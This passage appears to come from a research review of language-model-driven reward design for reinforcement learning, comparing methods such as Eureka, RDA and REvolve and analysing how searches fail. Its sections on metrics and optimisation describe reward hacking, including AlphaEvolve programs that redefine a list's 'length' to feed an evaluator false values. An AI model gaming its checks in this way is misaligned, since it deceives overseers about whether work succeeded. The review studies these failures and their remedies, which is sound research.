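In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compared their system, RDA, with Eureka, giving both the same model (GPT-5), instructions and training budget. On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA's policies succeeded 90% of the time and Eureka's 87%. On four humanoid tasks, Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. RDA's main advantage was in following the instructions, as judged by another language model.

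### The human baseline

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, repeats Eureka's claim to outperform human practitioners on 83% of tasks. But that comparison used only one human-written reference reward for each task. Researchers write such rewards so that other people can use their benchmark, and may stop improving them once their own agent performs adequately.

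The human-written reference rewards can be a very low standard. In Lee and colleagues' tests, policies trained with the dense reference rewards succeeded 74% of the time on the tabletop tasks but only 8% on the humanoid ones. The learning algorithm may be one reason, since Booth and colleagues found that a reward that suits one algorithm can fail with another. The human-written rewards also scored poorly for following instructions on the humanoid tasks, but Lee and colleagues wrote those instructions because the benchmark had none.

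Yang and colleagues copied the human rewards' scores from the Eureka paper instead of retraining policies on those rewards. This is risky because the same human reward can score quite differently from one paper to another, as it did on the object-turning task.

A fairer test would give an expert as many training runs as the search and let the expert see the same metric. None of these studies did that. They show that a search can often beat a benchmark's default reward, which is useful to someone who would otherwise use the default, but not that it can beat an expert who keeps revising the reward.

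### Six methods in one program

The broadest matched comparison is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. Their Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD) treats each method as a list of settings for the same search loop. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it, so small coding differences, such as tie-breaking rules, cannot affect the result.

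BIRD includes 14 published methods. The researchers compared six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA) on 21 tasks:

- ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm opens drawers, pushes objects and so on
- five simulated bodies and mechanisms in MuJoCo
- four Assistax tasks, in which a robot arm helps a person, for example by scratching an itch
- walking and crawling in HumanoidBench.

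Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the reward functions. Each search had five rounds of eight reward functions and trained 40 policies. Within each benchmark, all methods used the same learner with the same settings. The researchers repeated each search ten times per task on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times per task on the other benchmarks, so their error margins include variation between searches, unlike those of Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues.

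CARD, the exception, writes one reward per round and trained only four policies per search. The researchers ran it only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. It did worse than the other methods, but by less than one would expect with a tenth of their training.

REvolve was the strongest method overall, and only RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. This reverses the order in the table above, where RF-Agent outscored REvolve in all three rows.

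Matching the budgets also meant changing the methods' published settings, which train 112 policies per search for REvolve, 80 for Eureka and 20 for RDA. REvolve won with about a third of its usual budget, and with three islands instead of 13. RF-Agent had roughly half its usual budget, which may be too few trials for a tree search to return to its most promising branches.

It is unclear why REvolve outperformed Eureka, because the comparison doesn't test their differences separately. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, while Eureka keeps only the best one. REvolve also gives the language model a short Python summary of the environment instead of the full source code that Eureka provides.

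The methods that use a metric also had a good deal of human help. On Meta-World, they ranked rewards by the benchmark's success signal. On the other 11 tasks, they ranked rewards by the return each policy earned under a dense reference reward that people had already written by hand.

The comparison covers only robotic control, and the researchers did not vary the model that wrote the rewards. The choice of model may matter, because Gao and colleagues found a much larger gap between RF-Agent and Eureka with a weak model than with a strong one. The benchmarks are public, so Claude Opus 5's training data may have included some of the tasks and their rewards.

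### Testing thirty design choices

To find out which parts of these methods matter, the researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied. They used nine tasks and five searches for each combination, and divided each change in score by the normal spread of scores on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

- **Using the best saved policy.** The program saves the policy at intervals during training. The search then evaluates the saved policy with the highest return under the candidate reward, which avoids penalising a reward because its policy got worse near the end.
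- **Summarised feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the evaluation.
- **Task success as the score.** The search ranks rewards by whether their policies complete the task.
- **A four-turn history.** The prompt includes four turns of the earlier exchange, so the model can see more than its latest attempt.

The first of these produces a better policy from a training run without changing the reward, and the third improves how the search scores policies. So some of the improvement that papers attribute to better reward writing could come from how they train and score policies.

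A larger population, an island search, the environment's source code and advice on reward engineering showed no clear benefit. Feedback on each component of the reward showed no clear benefit either. Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka did much worse without this feedback, but they used GPT-4 and different tasks. A stronger model may need less help, or the feedback may matter mainly on tasks with more variables.

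The other 26 choices may still help, because a test on nine tasks can easily miss a small benefit and some choices may only work together. One of the four that appeared to help could also be a fluke, since testing 30 choices with 95% intervals should make about one useless choice look helpful by chance.

### A small search over search methods

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not mastered, usually changing one choice at a time. The last variant, ERA-U, beat RDA's success rate by 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32. It makes five changes to RDA:

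- The language model explains its idea before it writes the code.
- The search uses the best saved policy from each training run.
- The judge gives a continuous score, and does so twice.
- The judge sees numerical data about the robot's state as well as images.
- The search keeps its current reward until a new one beats it.

A second version, ERA-S, ranks rewards by the reference reward or success signal instead of the judge's score. In a rating based on pairwise comparisons across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U, which had no access to the metric, came second. Both kept their places when the researchers removed every task used during development, so the methods were not simply fitted to those tasks.

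The comparison still favours the new methods. The researchers tuned ERA-U for this learner and this language model, while the older methods ran with their published settings, often scaled down. ERA-U and ERA-S, like RDA, also start each policy from the best one found so far, so a policy in the fifth round can have had up to five times as much training as one that starts from scratch. This extra training probably explains little of the lead, since starting from the best policy showed no clear benefit, and Lee and colleagues found that it raised Eureka's success rate only from 50% to 55% on two tasks.

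The final step also combined several changes. The previous variant in this line of development led RDA by only 0.01. The final step switched to the best saved policy, turned off a rule that ended some training runs early, and raised the number of policies to 40, from between 24 and 30. The lead rose to 0.21, but some of that increase may come from more training.

In many of the variants, a program screened rewards before training by checking that each one gave an expert's demonstration a higher return than random behaviour. It rejected none of roughly 600 rewards. With a model as strong as Claude Opus 5, a useful screen would have to distinguish good rewards from mediocre ones, which is much harder.

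### Many candidates or many rounds

A search that can train 80 policies might try 80 rewards at once, refine a single reward 80 times, or do something in between. To compare these options, the researchers ran Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with between one and 80 rewards per round.

With 16 rewards in total, dividing them into rounds differently made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst. Feedback therefore seems to help on tasks that the model cannot solve on the first attempt.

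With 80 rewards, however, a single round without feedback did about as well as ten rounds of eight. The same was true on the three hardest tasks, though the margins of error were wide. Decreasing or increasing the number of rewards from round to round also made little difference.

This is surprising because revision is the central idea of Eureka, and Ma and colleagues had found that two rounds of 16 beat one round of 32. Most of the Meta-World tasks may be too easy for Claude Opus 5 to show the value of revision. But if the result holds more widely, a laboratory with enough machines could save time by training all 80 policies at once, since ten rounds take at least ten times as long as one training run.

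Research on using language models to search for other kinds of programs suggests the same. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared purpose-built systems with two simple methods. One draws independent programs from a model, and the other draws new batches after showing the model some earlier programs. In each of four fields, at least one simple method matched or beat a purpose-built system on the same budget.

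The result can also depend on what counts as an equal budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-examined 600 runs of evolutionary searches for programs. When the number of programs was equal, evolution used roughly six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as independent sampling. When they matched the tokens and removed programs that exploited the scoring, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on the same task, it led by 23% to 28%.

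Tokens probably matter less in reward search, where training usually takes most of the computation. BIRD's roughly 1,500 searches used about 2.2 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million each. BIRD did not study how to use less computation, so its results don't identify the best method when only a few training runs are possible.

The ranking might also change with a larger budget, so REvolve's lead at 40 policies may not hold at 400. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the method that looked worst on one task when each search ran once was the best when each ran 40 times.

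### How far the rewards moved

A search might improve policies by gradually rediscovering the benchmark's own reward. The BIRD researchers tested this with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Adjust both rewards to remove any potential-based shaping.
2. Calculate both adjusted rewards for the same set of moves between states, and find the correlation ρ between them.
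3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the two rewards differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

For each task, the researchers took 1,024 moves from the runs of a competent policy and used them to measure the distance between the reference reward and the best reward from each round of four search methods: Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method developed for the racing game Gran Turismo. On Meta-World, the distance stayed at about 0.2 for the first three methods and about 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On MuJoCo, it was between 0.3 and 0.45 for the four methods, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

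On Meta-World, the average distance between the generated rewards and the reference reward rose slightly over five rounds of revision for every method. Of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer to the reference, mainly because on two tasks they had started almost as far from it as random rewards. On both benchmarks, the correlation between a reward's closeness to the reference and the quality of the resulting policy was almost zero.

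So the searches found better policies without recovering the reference reward. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward for a learner need not resemble the designer's goal, and the observation in BIRD that most rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The first-round rewards were probably close to the reference because the number of sensible ways to reward an arm for reaching and moving an object is limited, though the model may also have memorized the published rewards.

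The measurement used only moves from competent policies, so it would miss any difference in how two rewards score strange behaviour that those policies never try.

### Running Eureka again with a small model

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) repeated Eureka on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to the simulator that Ma and colleagues used. They used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write the rewards. They ran ten complete searches per task, each with five rounds of eight rewards, and then trained four new policies under each final reward.

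They also tested their own system, LEARN-Opt, which does not need to be given a task metric or the simulator's source code. A person describes the robot and the goal in words. The language model then proposes performance metrics and writes programs that calculate them and rank the policies. The system chooses which reward to keep by a vote among three of these programs.

The table compares the final rewards with the simulator's default reward. The last four columns give the average and the best of the ten searches for each method.

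| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
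| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average search did worse than the default reward on every task with both methods, while the best of ten searches beat it on four of the five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a designer should run several searches and keep the best result. Ten searches take 400 training runs, the same number that Ma and colleagues used for each task in their five larger searches. The best-of-ten figures also somewhat overstate performance, because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best reward using the same test results they report.

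The small model probably contributed to the poor averages. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Eureka also averaged below the human reward with GPT-4o-mini, but above it with GPT-4o. Cardenoso and Caarls tried LEARN-Opt with several other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost all still averaged below the default. However, none of these models was among the strongest of the time. They attribute Eureka's near-total failure on the cabinet task to a mismatch between the stated goal and the source code Eureka received.

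LEARN-Opt was also run with the hand-written metrics that Eureka had used. On Ant, the average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. On the quadcopter, the average distance from the target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. On these two tasks, a hand-written metric made a single search much more dependable, though the average result was still slightly worse than with the default reward.

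## How automated reward search goes wrong

A hand-written metric made LEARN-Opt's searches more reliable, but a search optimises whatever the metric measures. If that differs from what the designer wants, the search may find rewards that exploit the difference. A search can also go wrong because the judge lacks access to the relevant behaviour, the reward code has a bug, or a training run does well by chance. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

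### When the metric leaves something out

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of what high-scoring policies look like. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of policies from reward searches on 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected.

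The humanoid robots looked worst, and some flailed frantically. HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking combines terms for upright posture, forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, and most of the searches ranked their candidates by this reward. Of the 67 walking and crawling policies in the study, nine scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

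The researchers also wrote two policies by hand to check whether the strange policies were just a product of reinforcement learning. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. The reference reward is therefore at least partly at fault, and a better search would not fix it.

There were only two raters, and both knew the purpose of the study, but few people would consider backward hopping a good way to walk. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence. Unnatural movement was less common on the other benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks, the raters considered 75 clips successful, and 11 of those looked clearly unnatural.

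The gap was more dangerous for a robot that scratched a patient's itch. Its policy also scored above 75% on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward includes a term for force, but a high total can still include a dangerous moment. If a robot earns 1 on each of 1,000 steps and loses 50 for a single crushing push, it still finishes with 950.

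A hard limit is a better way to express this requirement. The search could reject any policy that ever exceeds a safe force, whatever its score. The limit would not interfere with the rest of the metric, and nobody would have to decide how many good scratches make up for an injury. But a hard limit only covers harms the designer has thought of, and this one would not have stopped the backward hopping.

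People who write metrics for other automated searches face similar problems. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to evolve computer programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the user typically supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each program. The evaluator serves as the task metric, and they conclude that choosing it well is critical.

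*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but it often produced programs that exploited it. One program created a new type of list and redefined its "length", so the evaluator could receive a false value. One mathematician often thought an experiment was going well when "it was cheating".

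Reward search is partly protected against this kind of trick because the metric scores the trained policy's behaviour, not the language model's code. But the policy can still exploit a badly chosen metric, as the hopping robots did.

The mathematicians' metrics also needed shaping to make them easier to optimise, as in Faust and colleagues' Humanoid Standup experiments. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible, but the number of planes changed too rarely to show whether the search was getting closer. The mathematician asked about partial scores but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge.

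AlphaEvolve's interface includes a language model that checks each new experiment for known loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it caught many common ones before the search began, but new exploits still emerged during the runs. Mathematicians using the system got better results when they ran a short experiment first, watched what it did, corrected the evaluator and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues helped to build the system, and they did not count how often exploits occurred or how many the checker prevented.

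Short trial runs seem the best general remedy for a bad metric. A designer could run one round of a reward search, watch the highest-scoring policies and fix the metric before running the remaining rounds. This takes human time, especially when the loophole is hard to notice. The designer may also have to revise the metric repeatedly, much like the reward tuning that the search was supposed to replace.

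### When the judge cannot see what matters

Replacing the metric with a human or a vision-language model helps only if the judge can see whether the robot has done the task. The table compares the two raters' completion scores with the benchmarks' own scores, all from 0 to 1. The correlation measures how closely the two rankings of the clips agree.

| Benchmark | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human score |
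|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations in the last two rows probably have opposite causes. On Assistax, people gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place. On HumanoidBench, people gave lower scores because the benchmark rewarded movements they did not accept as walking or crawling. The human scores are therefore more trustworthy on HumanoidBench than on Assistax. The correlations are also imprecise, with a 95% interval for Assistax of 0.00 to 0.76.

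A vision-language model has the same difficulty. In the BIRD experiments, the judge received 20 evenly spaced frames from each recording. Most tasks had episodes of 1,000 steps, so the frames were about 50 steps apart. A brief, violent push could easily fall between two frames, and even a frame that caught it would not show how hard the robot was pressing.

Sometimes the judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips, and then re-rendered them from a better view. They also found that some written task descriptions were inaccurate. A judge can produce a plausible score in both cases, so researchers can't detect either problem from the score alone.

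The model's completion ratings also differed more from the benchmark score for high-scoring policies, by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice as much as for other policies. Human ratings differed from it by about 0.23 at every score level. Some of the model's difference may have been justified, since a high benchmark score can be wrong. But if most of it was error, a search that relies on the model's ratings gets less accurate feedback once its policies become good.

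Giving the judge measurements as well as images would help. ERA-U, the new method that did best without access to the metric, already gives its judge the robot's state. A designer could also test the judge in advance on clips with known outcomes, including deliberately bad ones such as the backward hop.

Human preferences, which REvolve was designed to use, work well when the fault is visible, because people can reject a flailing walk without needing a formula for it. But they cannot see contact force, and they often disagree about style. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, though these figures come from only 24 and 17 clips, respectively. For the scratching robot, a force sensor would be far more useful than more raters.

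### When the generated reward is faulty

Even with a good metric, a language model can write a bad reward, and the search can reject it only after training a policy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong in the reward code and whether the model can repair it in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Most of their tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without shaping, it earns a reward only when it reaches the goal.

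A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote Python functions that added shaping to this reward. The functions could use the agent's position, what it was carrying and short text descriptions of events. Wang and colleagues found two common faults:

- **Reward flooding.** The reward pays for something the agent can do over and over. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward. If reaching the goal is worth 1, then 50 steps in any direction are worth just as much. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts.
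- **Misread interfaces.** The code misunderstands the environment. It may confuse the numbers that stand for different actions, for example, or ask for information that the simulator does not provide.

A rarer fault was a bonus too small to guide the agent. This fault was hard to tell apart from a failure of the learning algorithm.

Wang and colleagues try to catch and fix flawed reward functions by training a policy briefly and checking its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the language model receives a warning that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task. If both reward and success are below 0.1, the warning is that the shaping may be too weak. The model then revises the code, up to three times, and a new policy trains for 3,000 episodes with the final version.

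The table gives the success rates for five of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | With revisions | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

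Any reasonable shaping would produce most of the rise from 2.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent did best with the plain task reward and no shaping. A search could miss this if it never tries the plain task reward, so it should include that reward among its candidates.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out why the revisions helped. This table gives the results on the two tasks where the full method had done best.

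| Version | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with extra training | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revisions using only performance figures | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Performance figures and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full method, with specific warnings as well | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |

The list of common mistakes seems to explain much of the gain, especially on KeyCorridor. Extra training does not explain the gain. The specific warnings may add something, but the difference between the third and fourth rows was not statistically significant. The full method's lead over writing three rewards and keeping the best was not statistically significant either.

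These comparisons also favour the revised rewards because the model did not have the list of mistakes when it made its single attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with three language models. Both versions received a complete description of the interface and the same advice about mistakes, and each pair started from the same reward.

| Language model | Task | One attempt | With revisions |
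|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons, but the test had little chance of detecting an effect, so this does not show that revision does nothing. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, six of the ten pairs were tied and the other four improved. If revision had no effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, a p-value of 0.125, which the correction raises to 0.75. With only four pairs changing, the result could not have been significant, however large the improvements were.

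The stricter test does show that better instructions remove much of the need for repairs. With the complete description, every initial and final reward passed an automatic check for invented fields and invalid actions. Haiku's first attempts on DoorKey had a success rate of 79.2%, compared with 58.3% in the main experiment. The obvious first remedy for misread interfaces is therefore a complete description. For flooding, a designer can tell the model to write rewards that give each bonus only once per episode. A one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best, but the agent cannot collect it repeatedly by walking in circles.

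Automatic warnings are riskier, because they can be wrong. When Wang and colleagues turned off the warning about flooding, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though in only three runs. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the warning went off every time. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero next to rewards of around 2,000. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

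A new warning based on whether the return was rising or falling stopped these false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. On Hopper, the original method reached a return of 525, while an agent trained with the standard reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. The agent needed more training, which debugging the reward could not provide.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the reward function mattered compared with chance. For each of four tasks, they trained policies under five generated rewards, using the same five random seeds for each reward to set the chance events in training. Differences between rewards accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success on DoorKey (interval 66% to 100%), 50% on KeyCorridor and only 7% on Hopper. The intervals for KeyCorridor and Hopper are very wide, but the contrast between tasks is plausible. A reward that fails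 once on DoorKey is usually worth replacing, while one that fails once on Hopper might do much better on the next run.

### When the winner is lucky

When training results vary by chance, the highest score in a search is likely to overestimate how well that reward performs on average. Suppose a search tries 40 rewards, each of which would lead to a 50% success rate on average. If the success rates of single training runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of the 40 will score about 72%. The apparent 22-point improvement would be due entirely to chance.

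Real reward functions differ in quality, so the winner is usually somewhat better than average. How much better depends on how much results vary between reward functions compared with how much they vary between training runs of the same function. The next table assumes that both kinds of variation are normally distributed and compares two ways to use 40 training runs. Gains are in percentage points above the average reward function.

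| Typical variation | How the search uses 40 runs | Apparent gain of the winner | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 between rewards, 10 between runs | 40 rewards, one run each | 24 | 5 |
| 5 between rewards, 10 between runs | 10 rewards, four runs each | 11 | 5 |
| 10 between rewards, 5 between runs | 40 rewards, one run each | 24 | 19 |
| 10 between rewards, 5 between runs | 10 rewards, four runs each | 16 | 15 |

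When chance affects scores more than the choice of reward does, testing ten rewards four times each finds a winner about as good as testing 40 rewards once, and exaggerates its quality much less. When the rewards differ greatly, as they seemed to on DoorKey, trying more of them works better. A designer could find out which case applies before the main search by running a short experiment like Wang and colleagues' grid of rewards and seeds.

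Training new policies under the winning reward gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, as long as nobody uses the new results to choose again. Ma and colleagues did this with Eureka's final rewards. Retraining corrects the winner's score, but the search may still have missed a better reward that scored badly by chance and was dropped earlier. Retraining policies under the best few rewards, instead of only the winner, can reduce this risk.

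AlphaEvolve's users face a milder version of this problem. One mathematician could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". The problem is milder because a valid mathematical construction stays valid even if the program found it by luck, whereas a reward that worked once by luck may be useless to the next person who trains with it.

A search can also select a reward because it suits one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that human designers overfit rewards in this way, and an automated search that always trains with the same algorithm cannot detect the problem. Wang and colleagues used PPO throughout and acknowledge that some of the faults they found may come from how PPO interacts with the rewards. The BIRD comparison also used one learner for each benchmark. Neither study retrained policies under its winning rewards with a different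 algorithm.

The evidence from other kinds of search is encouraging but limited. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward still helped agents that used Q-learning, and the rewards that EvoNav screened with A2C did well with PPO. It is still worth testing a reward with at least one other learning algorithm before publishing it for others to use.

### When optimisation gets stronger

An imperfect reward may work well with a weak learner and fail with a strong one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early experiment on reward hacking. They trained agents on proxy rewards that differed from the true reward, and varied the agents' capability by changing their model size, how finely they could control their actions, the noise in their observations and the amount of training. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true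 reward than the weaker ones.

Sometimes, beyond a certain level of capability, an agent suddenly switched to a different kind of behaviour and its true reward dropped sharply. The boat race shows how this can happen. Suppose finishing the race earns 100 points and a clumsy agent could earn only 95 by circling in the lagoon, so it finishes the race. If a slightly more skilful agent could earn 105 there, its best policy is to circle for ever. Its score is only 5% higher, but it never finishes a race.

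A designer who watched only the proxy reward would see steady progress, and tests on weaker agents would not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed research on detecting abnormal policies directly and provided some simple detectors as a starting point.

That experiment varied the learner and kept the proxy reward fixed. A reward search also optimises the task metric, so the same thing could happen if the metric is a poor proxy. A search with few trials might find only ordinary ways to score well, while a longer one might find a loophole in the metric.

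Using human preferences as the metric does not remove this danger if a model learns to predict them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses the problem for systems that generate outputs, such as language models. It writes the learned reward as

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s,

where q is how acceptable an output really is, and s is some irrelevant feature that people's recorded choices happened to favour. The weight α measures how well the reward matches real acceptability. Training makes outputs with a high r more common, multiplying their frequency by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

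In an invented example with α = 0.4, 90% of outputs are ordinary at first (q = 0.5, s = 0), 9.9% are good (q = 1, s = 0) and 0.1% are bad but have the irrelevant feature (q = 0, s = 1). Their rewards are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively.

| Strength of optimisation | Average learned reward | Average real acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 55% |
| Mild (λ = 0.1) | 0.30 | 70% |
| Strong (λ = 0.04) | 0.51 | 40% |
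| Very strong (λ = 0.02) | 0.60 | 0.4% |

Mild optimisation helps because good outputs are initially more common than deceptive ones, but strong optimisation favours the outputs with the highest reward, however rare they were. The learned reward rises all the way down the table, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop. People who watch new policies in every round have an advantage over a fixed model of their past preferences, because they can object to a trick they have not seen before.

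*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger reward searches will widen the gap between benchmark scores and natural behaviour, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The researchers did not test this prediction, and their naturalness ratings only partially support it. Across 214 clips, policies with higher benchmark scores tended to look more natural (correlation 0.47), but on HumanoidBench even the best-scoring policies looked unnatural. Testing the prediction properly would require running short and long searches on the same tasks and having people rate how natural the best policies from each look.

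Until someone does that, a sensible precaution is to keep one measure out of the search. The scratching robot did well on the reference reward but badly on a separate reward that Assistax provides to represent human preferences. None of the searches had used that reward to choose candidates, so it could still expose the problem. The held-out measure could be expensive, such as ratings from a panel of nurses, because only the finalists would need it. But it stops being independent if the designer keeps running new searches until one passes.

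## Searched rewards on real robots, in commercial games and in language-model training

Running a robot in the real world tests a searched reward under conditions that the search in simulation never optimised for. A reward that works only because of a quirk in the simulated physics will probably fail there. In racing games and language-model training, it is often hard to write any metric for fair driving or a good answer. Researchers have tried searched rewards in all these settings, but people still did much of the design by hand.

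### Driving a robot through an office

The Google group that compared tuning the reward with tuning the learner had first used its weight search on a wheeled robot that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018), the robot had two tasks, reaching a nearby goal and following a long path marked by waypoints. The researchers chose the task metrics, which were whether the robot reached the goal and the fraction of waypoints it reached, and wrote six reward terms for the first task and four for the second. The search set the weights and a few related numbers, such as the spacing of the waypoints. A second search then chose the size of each layer in the neural networks.

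Training 1,000 agents took 12 days. The agents learned in a small simulated office without moving obstacles, and Chiang and colleagues then tested the best ones in three simulated buildings 7 to 30 times as large. The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are over a conventional planning method. The gains over policies with hand-tuned rewards were smaller. The searched policy followed 98.7% of paths successfully, compared with 88.3% for the hand-tuned one, and reached 89% of goals, compared with 86.5%. The hand-tuned policies also lacked the second search, so some of the difference may come from the networks.

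The hand-tuned policies kept switching between forward and reverse, which made the robot twirl, while the searched policies drove smoothly forwards. Twirling was slow, and it was risky because the scanner covered only 220 degrees and could not detect obstacles behind the robot. The metric did not measure twirling directly, but it favored policies that avoided it, because a robot that backs into walls reaches fewer waypoints.

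The searched weights look questionable under Knox and colleagues' sanity checks. The goal-reaching reward gives 16 for arriving and subtracts 0.446 for each step of a fifth of a second, but only 0.12 for a collision. The policy probably avoided walls because a crash would stop it from arriving and because another term rewarded it for keeping its distance. In the path-following reward, the same search set the collision penalty to 34.

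On a physical Fetch robot, the path-following policy completed an 80-metre route three times without a collision. The robot also got through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself in all four attempts. These few runs are encouraging, but Chiang and colleagues describe no robot runs with the hand-tuned policies, so the tests don't show whether the searched policies work better on the robot.

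### A running robot and a yoga ball

The team behind Eureka extended it to physical robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, combined reward search with *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulated physics during training so that the policy can cope with a real machine that differs from the model. Designers usually choose by hand which properties to vary and by how much. DrEureka automates this in three stages:

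1. Eureka's loop searches for a reward, with a safety instruction added to the prompt.
2. A program changes one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction or motor strength, and records the range over which the trained policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 chooses narrower ranges within these limits. It does this 16 times, and new policies train under each set of ranges.

The researchers wrote the task metric. For a four-legged Go1 robot that should run at 2 metres per second, each time step scores e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed. The score is 1 at the target speed and about 0.02 at 1 metre per second.

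The table shows how the policies did on a real 5-metre track. The human-designed reward and ranges came from an earlier project on the same robot.

| Reward | Physics ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
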